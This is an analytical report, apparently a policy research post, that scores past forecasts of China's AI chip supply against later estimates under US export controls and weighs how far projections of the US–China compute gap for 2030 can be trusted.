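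Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller chip count better than the larger one. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would buy about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost nearly $19 billion at that price. Either Nvidia did not count most of them as sales in that quarter, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

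The table compares Grunewald's forecast with the best available estimates, all in B300-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Forecast for 2026 | Estimated outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | 16,000 | 0.08 |
| Ascends and smuggled chips | 128,000 | 592,000 | 4.6 |
| Total | 320,000 | 608,000 | 1.9 |

The second row combines Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's full-year production with a rough figure for smuggling. The smuggling figure is based on trade records that Nanos and colleagues examined, which imply about 350,000 chips. Those chips equal 240,000 B300-equivalents if smugglers carried the same mix that Epoch AI assumes for 2025.

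The total is almost exactly at the upper end of Grunewald's interval. If the true smuggling figure is half as large, the total is 488,000, well inside it. The forecast of the total was respectable, but it came from two large errors in opposite directions. Grunewald thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold Huawei back more than it did.

The forecast was meant to measure usable compute, so the score excludes the chips sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse, which aren't training anything. Counting them would be defensible, since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The H200 forecast would then be too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of too high by a factor of 12, and the total would be far above the interval.

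Beijing's decisions caused the H200 error, and an earlier import ban had given some warning. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) noted that Chinese regulators had recently banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. It still predicted that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of H200s, because China made nothing comparable and had not restricted them. In July The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total and wanted companies to use Chinese chips to serve their models. Even if all of those had arrived, Grunewald's figure would have been more than double the actual number.

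### The rule on overseas data centers

Grunewald left rented chips out of his forecast because Chinese companies don't own them. He noted that one cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, more than three quarters of his total for China. King estimated in May that rented US cloud compute could already be adding over 60% to China's supply.

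In November Washington moved to close that channel. BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with a combined processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s:

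12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain sales to US-owned companies. Forecasters who ignored rented compute underestimated China's compute in 2025. With these license requirements, extrapolating from current rental may lead forecasters to overestimate it in 2027.

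Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates how much depends on such choices. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad. If Washington strictly enforced the limits on rental and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses, the US lead in 2027 would be 12 to one instead of six to one. A forecaster with perfect information about every chip factory could therefore still be wrong about the lead by a factor of two after misjudging US policy.

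### Years between a rule and its effect

Even a rule that works takes time to show up in AI models. In 2025 Grunewald estimated the delays for different kinds of control.

| What the control restricts | Delay before it affects chip supply | Delay before it affects AI models |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 6 to 12 months, the time to buy and install them | Another 6 to 18 months, the time to develop and train a model |
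| High-bandwidth memory, chip design software | Probably between those for AI chips and chipmaking tools | Probably between those for AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| Chipmaking tools | Several years: late 2020s for a rule made in 2025 | Another 1 to 2 years, so around 2030 |

A chip shortage affects companies that serve finished models sooner, because they don't have to train anything first. For chipmaking tools, Grunewald pointed to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China has been unable to buy since 2019. He thought the damage to SMIC was apparent by 2023, four years later.

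Stockpiles lengthen these delays because Chinese companies bought chipmaking tools and memory ahead of the rules, and the chips they already owned kept working. IFP finds that developers have used each recent generation of AI chips to train leading models for roughly four years. By that measure, the H800s of 2023 could still help train competitive models in 2026.

Forecasters who ignored the delays before the controls had an effect were too pessimistic about China's first few years. Critics who announced that the policy had failed also ignored these delays. When SemiAnalysis ran the headline "US Sanctions Have Failed" in September 2023, chipmaking tools bought before October 2022 were still running. On Grunewald's timetable, the 2022 limits on tools should start to affect Chinese models only around 2027.

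Supporters of the controls can attribute the success of Chinese models to a delay in the controls' effects only for a limited time. The October 2023 chip limits should have begun to affect models between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, so CSIS had a good case in March 2025 for describing DeepSeek's success as largely a lagging effect of the flawed first rule. But Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, after that period, and was still only about five months behind. H20s, smuggled chips and rented chips explain that better than the delay does.

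### The boom in US spending

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing chips and systems at $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. It was $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, a ninefold increase in two years. Compute grew even faster because newer chips provided more of it per dollar.

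Chinese purchases grew, but more slowly than purchases elsewhere, so forecasters who looked only at Chinese purchases overestimated China's share of the world's compute.

Forecasters in October 2022 could hardly have known about ChatGPT. But forecasts of China's share of global AI compute also depended on how much the rest of the world would buy, and few forecasters said how much they expected that to be.

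### From a shortage of chips to a shortage of ability

DeepSeek discredited the forecasts that Chinese AI would lag by years. Most of these forecasts gave little argument for why a shortage of chips would make Chinese models less capable. They left out better methods and distillation, and so overestimated the lag.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) argued that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. It argued that the compute shortage, if it mattered, was more likely to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve. An executive at Tencent's cloud business had suggested that the shortage could slow AI adoption.

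AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies built data centers and ran them badly. China can have idle chips and still face a shortage, because chips in a small, unreliable data center are little use to a company that needs thousands of them in one place. If the reports are even roughly right, the number of chips China owns is a poor guide to how much AI work it does.

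### The forecasters' interests

Many forecasters had a stake in the policy. Chip equipment makers warned of a "death spiral" if they lost Chinese sales, but the first two years of controls seem to have been very good for their business, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2025). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had chips to sell, and Jeffrey Kessler was in charge of the controls when he told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 chips. A month later, AI Frontiers cited the same figure as evidence that the controls had made China a marginal producer.

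Advocates of strict controls have interests too. IFP argued against selling the H200 to China, and its argument was stronger the more chips China would buy. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 exports, that could fall to as little as 1.2 times. IFP presented these figures as scenarios and stated its assumptions, but the 1.2 figure depended on Chinese purchases that Beijing then blocked.

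Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell those same chips, which made sense only if it also expected Chinese customers to buy them. The two sides disagreed about whether the sales were a good idea, but both assumed the demand was there and overlooked how firmly Beijing might refuse.

Forecasters' interests are a reason to ask them for numbers and dates, but they don't show who is right. Huang's interest was at least as strong as Kessler's, and he was closer to right about how many chips Huawei would make.

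Vague wording has let both camps claim success. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Sanders, who defends the controls, says they are still effective because they impose a "large differential cost" on Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Both statements are probably true, and neither is evidence against the other. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2023 that the rules would not "ultimately" stop China, but gave no deadline.

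Sanders's claim could easily be turned into a forecast that anyone could check against prices, such as that an H200 server will cost at least twice as much in Shanghai as in Singapore at the end of 2027.

### China without the controls

A claim about what the controls did can't be scored like a forecast, because nobody can observe the last term of this subtraction:

effect of the controls = China's compute with them − China's compute without them

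A forecaster can predict China's compute correctly but misunderstand why it reached that level. Anyone who credits or blames the controls has to argue for a specific account of what would have happened in China without them.

Supporters of the controls offer the most concrete counterfactual. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if US pressure had not led the Netherlands to block the sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more with the government's help, and could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, able to meet much of the Chinese demand that Nvidia filled. The sale was blocked, but the rest of the argument relies on successive guesses about investment and engineering. The Dutch decision also came before the 2022 rule, so it is little evidence of what that rule added.

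Prices offer more direct evidence of scarcity. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, which is over $100,000 a chip and about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers don't pay that much if they can easily get something equally good. But Beijing's refusal to admit the chips in Hong Kong must account for part of the price, and worldwide demand may account for some too.

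Critics can point to a statistical comparison. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers made their own copies of public language-model software, known as forks. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per software project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls on computing hardware. American projects serve here as a stand-in for what Chinese ones would have done without the controls, so the extra rise in China is:

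0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 toward methods that need less compute. Both results are consistent with the controls having pushed Chinese developers toward open models and efficiency. But the comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved together without the controls, and other news may have affected them differently. China was also already promoting open-source software before the controls. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association rather than proof of a cause. Forks also measure programmers' activity, which doesn't necessarily lead to better models.

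Supporters and critics of the controls could both be right. The controls may have left China with less compute in 2026 than it would otherwise have had, but also given it a stronger chip industry and more efficient developers for the 2030s. Supporters usually cite the compute China lacks now, while critics cite the industry it may have later, so evidence for one side often does little to refute the other.

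## How far should projections for 2030 be trusted?

In the main projections, the United States still has far more AI compute than China in 2030, and the record gives little reason to doubt that. Estimates of US compute range from three to 17 times China's. Forecasters have missed some of the figures behind such ratios by a larger factor than the difference between these estimates.

### What each projection measures

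The most detailed projection, from Epoch AI in September 2026, compares the yearly output of Huawei and Nvidia. It estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2028 if it could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only from Chinese suppliers. That is roughly 1% of the nearly 100 million expected from Nvidia.

Huawei would still be growing fast. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates for CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which was starting 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would be starting 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to about nine times, so the overall gap would only halve, from almost 200 to one:

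11 × 9 ≈ 100

Epoch AI gives only a rough, optimistic case for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

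In December 2026, Rhodium Group projected a broader ratio of US compute to all the compute Chinese firms can use. Its four projections for 2030 depend on US policy and on how fast China expands chip production.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms may rent chips from big US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
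| Strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, no H200 licenses | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire used Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps to calculate that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He projected that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027.

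The oldest of these projections comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, with China's share steady at 12%. A member of the AI 2027 team has written that China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and capability after 2030. By then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, while US companies would be running short of electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites the same team's assumption that China's share will rise from 11% in 2026 to almost 16% by the end of the decade, against 84% for the United States.

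| Projection | Quantity | Treatment of US policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Huawei's yearly output ÷ Nvidia's | Fixed, and no foreign memory | About 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Huawei's yearly output | Fixed | 12 to 18 million H100e, optimistic case |
| McGuire, 2027 | Huawei's yearly output ÷ Nvidia's | Fixed | 1% to 2% |
| Rhodium Group, 2030 | US stock ÷ compute available to Chinese firms | Varied | 3 to 17 |
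| Dean, end of 2027 | China's share of the world's stock | Fixed, with weak enforcement | About 12% |
| AI 2027 team, end of decade | China's share of the world's compute | Not stated | Almost 16% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Huawei could make 1% as much compute as Nvidia in a year while Chinese firms had access to 6% as much as the United States (17 to one), or even 20% (five to one), because those firms also use older chips, other Chinese designers' chips, imports and rented chips. Huawei's own figure also depends on which chips are counted, since those with Chinese HBM account for only 121,000 of the 880,000 H100e expected in 2026.

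Policy explains much of the remaining disagreement. In Rhodium's figures, stricter enforcement more than triples the gap if Chinese production grows slowly. If production grows quickly, the gap widens only from three to five, because domestic chips can replace some of the lost foreign ones. Epoch AI and McGuire don't give a range for policy, so their results can look more certain than Rhodium's.

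Projections also depend on the unit of measurement and on which chips are counted. Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Dean counted only chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, which leaves out China's 1.5 million H20s.

### China's own target

In September 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a five-year plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). It set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. The plan doesn't name a number format, but a Xinhua report, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), gives the same 2025 total and specifies 16-bit operations. On that basis the target converts to:

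9,800 × 10^18 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 9.9 million H100e

If the chips gain as little from 8-bit arithmetic as those in the Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, the total would be closer to 5.5 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei alone would make more chips in 2030 than either figure for the total stock. Officials evidently either didn't base the plan on that case or chose a number they were sure to reach.

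The 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOPS looks easy to reach, since it requires growth of 44% a year from 2025. A dispatch on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics reported 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported another official count of 2,400 for the same month. Even starting from the lower count and growing only as fast as in the first half of 2026, China would pass the target before the end of 2028. IDC had projected 2,782 exaFLOPS for 2028, a level China may reach about two years early.

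MIIT also plans hardly any increase in spending. The plan puts investment in all information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan over five years, up from 3.7 trillion in the previous five. The new total is about $566 billion, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). Dean expected the world to spend $1 trillion on AI data centers in 2027 alone.

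MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set the earlier target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025. That target counted 32-bit operations, so it can't show how reliable the new one is.

China would be far behind the United States if it reached exactly its 2030 target of 9.9 million H100e. If 72% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 was in the United States, and the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output goes there, US companies will have about 31 million by the end of this year, already three times China's 2030 target. For Rhodium's projected three-to-one gap to be right, Chinese firms would have to far exceed the target or rent a great deal of compute abroad, or US construction would have to almost stop.

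### What if the forecasters are as wrong as before?

The table scores forecasts of Ascend production against Epoch AI's current estimates. It adds forecasts by McGuire and SemiAnalysis to the two already scored for 2025.

| Forecast | Year | Chips forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 | 800,000 | At least 4 |
| Huawei's reported target | 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
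| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | 1.0 |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only, September 2025 | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1.5 million | 5 to 6 |

These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.3 (the geometric mean), and none was noticeably too high. The worst miss, Kessler's, was larger when measured in compute than in chips. If he meant the weaker 910B, Huawei produced seven times as much compute as he allowed for.

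Suppose Epoch AI's figure for 2028 is too low by that factor of seven:

1 million × 7 = 7 million H100e

7 million ÷ 100 million = 7%

Nvidia would still make about 14 times as much compute as Huawei. The gap would therefore be wide, but the 1% figure would be wrong, and so would Epoch AI's range, which keeps the gap above 20 to one even at its extremes. If Nvidia also made only half as much as expected, the gap would be seven to one. Huawei would match Nvidia only if Epoch AI's figure for Huawei were too low by a factor of 100.

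Epoch AI ran a similar test. It supposed that Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to 11 million H100e, 11% of Nvidia's.

The optimistic case for 2030 holds up less well. Seven times 12 to 18 million is 84 to 126 million H100e, about as much as Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. But Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after that. If it grows as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch AI expects from 2026 to 2028, Nvidia will make about 435 million H100e in 2030, roughly 3.5 to five times the optimistic figure.

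A miss that large is also hard to reconcile with the supply of memory. The optimistic case uses 600,000 HBM wafers a month. Seven times that would be 4.2 million, but some estimates put China's total HBM capacity at 1.4 million a month at the end of 2030. Huawei would have to get most of the extra memory from abroad or use slower kinds. Multiplying an optimistic case by the worst error on record is therefore a very harsh test.

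### Why errors may grow

Multiplying by seven assumes that future errors will resemble Kessler's. He overlooked foreign parts that Huawei already held, whereas Epoch AI deliberately left such parts out of its baseline. Seven is still a reasonable allowance for those parts, because Huawei's expected output in 2026 is about seven times what Chinese HBM alone would support. The rest depends on stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. The stockpile should run out this year, so the same allowance may be too large for 2028.

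The test also assumes that errors don't grow with time. Kessler was forecasting less than seven months ahead, while a September 2026 projection for the end of 2030 looks more than four years ahead. An error in the growth rate compounds:

error factor after n years = (actual growth ÷ forecast growth)^n

If a forecaster expects output to double every year and it triples instead, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 5.1 after four. To close a hundredfold gap in two years, the forecast's yearly growth factor would have to be off by a factor of 10, but over four years a factor of 3.2 would be enough. Metaculus's forecast of the 2030 gap in training runs is already about 15 times too low, with three years to go.

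Several constraints on China may also loosen at about the same time. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to have their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to add stacked layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, to its Ascend line in 2030, and it expects a large jump in the density of its phone chips in 2031. A projection that ends in 2030 is therefore little help in judging whether the AI 2027 team is right about later years.

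### Which inputs have been reliable?

Every projection combines several kinds of input, and some have a much better record than others.

| Input | Earlier forecast | Error factor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory supply | Ascends made with Chinese HBM in 2026 | 0.8 to 1 | Good for the memory itself, poor as a ceiling on all chips |
| Company roadmaps | Wider gap per chip after 2025 | Direction right | Good for chip designs, poor for volumes |
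| US spending | World stock at the end of 2025 | About 1.1 | Fair, over short periods |
| Policy | Legal imports of H200s in 2026 | 0.08 | Poor |
| Illicit supply | Chips smuggled in 2025 | 40 to 50 | Very poor |
| From compute to capability | A lag of five to ten years | 0.06 to 0.12 | Very poor |

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI now expects Chinese HBM to go into 240,000 chips, each with less memory than a 910C. The forecast was therefore decent, at about 1.5 times Epoch's estimate in gigabytes. But SemiAnalysis had also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei now plans to ship 750,000 chips that use it, so a forecast based on a shortage of one part can fail if engineers find a way to do without that part.

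Analysts also disagree about how far behind Chinese memory is. *Escape Velocity*, from the industry research firm Futurum, puts Chinese HBM one generation behind, with a chance to catch up in 2028. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind.

In July 2025 Epoch AI found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from roughly tenfold in 2018 to threefold. McGuire expected the gap to widen, based on company roadmaps, rather than keep narrowing as the trend suggested, and so far he has been right. Nvidia's B300 is now about seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, though that comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, which favors newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin is supposed to raise the ratio to 17.5 next year.

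The companies have kept fairly close to their schedules. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026. But Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028, and each chip may have as little as 192 gigabytes of memory instead of the terabyte initially reported. Roadmaps also don't show how many chips a company can make.

**US spending.** Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and the best estimate is about 20 million. The forecast was close partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI finds that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a starting stock of under 7 million, while Dean assumed 8.5 million and slower growth. Dean's growth assumption is already causing a larger error, as Nvidia's sales alone should add 23 million H100e in 2026 and take the stock past the 40 million Dean forecast. No projection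 here includes a slump in US investment, which would lead to overestimates instead.

Projections depend on US and Chinese policy, which is hard to predict. McGuire called Beijing's refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but Beijing kept out most H200s too. His scenario of 3 million H200 exports in 2026, which wasn't meant as a forecast, was about 75 times the number that legally reached the mainland. Rhodium handles this uncertainty better by giving results for two US policies and expecting the real outcome to fall between them, but it doesn't give separate results for Beijing's possible policies.

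Estimates of how many chips smugglers have already moved still differ widely, from Epoch AI's to the much higher one that Nanos and colleagues repeated on December 4, 2026. This disagreement matters most for Rhodium's 17-to-one result, which holds only if the US government stops most smuggling.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) judged the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. The judgment on models is generous to Chinese developers, whose models usually trail by several months. Even so, inferring a capability lag directly from a projected compute ratio for 2030 would repeat the worst forecasting mistake of 2023 and 2024.

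### A small circle of forecasters

These projections come from several organizations, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production. Europe 2031 says its forecast draws heavily on AI 2027's. Dean thanked Erich Grunewald and Konstantin Pilz, whose own estimates have featured in much of this debate. Goujon and Reynolds worked on both of Rhodium's analyses. If a widely used figure, such as the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, is wrong, several projections will be wrong too.

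The organizations that make the forecasts also estimate many of the outcomes. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 chips for 2025 nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000, but the two figures may share sources. Estimates of outcomes also change. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e is higher than Epoch AI's January 2026 count, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but lower than the 20 million that Epoch AI's later data imply.

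Some checks come from outside this group of sources. The official Chinese total for 2025 is roughly consistent with ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, and ChinaTalk's separate demand-side estimate is roughly consistent with its overall total. Such checks can reveal a fivefold error but not a 30% error.

Errors of that smaller kind don't change the conclusion of the worked test. If Huawei made 1.2 million chips in 2025, one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate, Kessler's error in compute grows from a factor of seven to about 10.5. An error that large in the 2028 projection would still leave Nvidia more than nine times ahead.

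Another problem is that people remember Kessler's number because it was so wrong, while few remember SemiAnalysis's accurate one from three months later. Picking out the biggest misses makes forecasters look worse than they are, so 2.3 is a better guide than seven to the error to expect normally. But the six forecasts in the table are too few to support a precise correction. They cover only two years and come from four sources, and one was a company's production target.

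### AI that speeds up research

The past may also be a poor guide if AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. Rhodium describes two opposing views. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute, because the first country to fully automate AI research could pull decisively ahead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls expect a more gradual process.

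Faster research would probably affect projections of capability sooner than projections of compute, because a better training method can spread through software in weeks, while a new memory factory takes years to build. Dean assumed that AI would do much of a leading company's research in 2027 but would improve hardware only slightly that year, making the average new chip 2.4 times as good as an H100 instead of 2.2 times.

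By 2030 AI could have a much larger effect on chip production and design. It might help Chinese engineers get more working chips from each wafer, or help Nvidia design better chips, but there is no past data for estimating either effect. The relation between compute and capability could also change. Chinese developers have stayed only months behind partly because they could learn from American models. If US companies kept their best models for internal research, Chinese developers could fall much further behind even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

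### What a 2030 projection should state

A forecaster who wanted readers to be able to score a projection in 2030 would specify a quantity and a date, such as the stock of AI chips physically in mainland China on December 31, 2030. They would state whether smuggled and rented chips count and which number format they used to convert chips into computing power. They would forecast the Chinese and US totals as well as their ratio, because large errors in the two totals can cancel out in the ratio. They would also name who will estimate the outcome, preferably someone else.

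The forecaster should give a 90% interval for each policy and a probability for the policy itself. Rhodium's four results show how much that would add. If all four were equally likely, the central estimate would be their geometric mean:

(3 × 5 × 5 × 17)^(1/4) ≈ 6

Six to one is close to the current ratio of about seven to one in chips acquired since 2022, although the two measures differ. Someone who thought strict enforcement and slow Chinese growth much more likely than the other scenarios would expect a far higher ratio. Rhodium's published summary gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether Rhodium would expect six to one or the higher ratio.

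Forecasters should also make predictions that can be checked well before 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and satellite images will show whether the buildings are running. CXMT's HBM production in 2027 would be a better test of the 2030 projections, since Epoch AI's figures depend on it. If CXMT is starting 110,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027, rather than the expected 55,000, forecasters should raise their estimates of Huawei's output.
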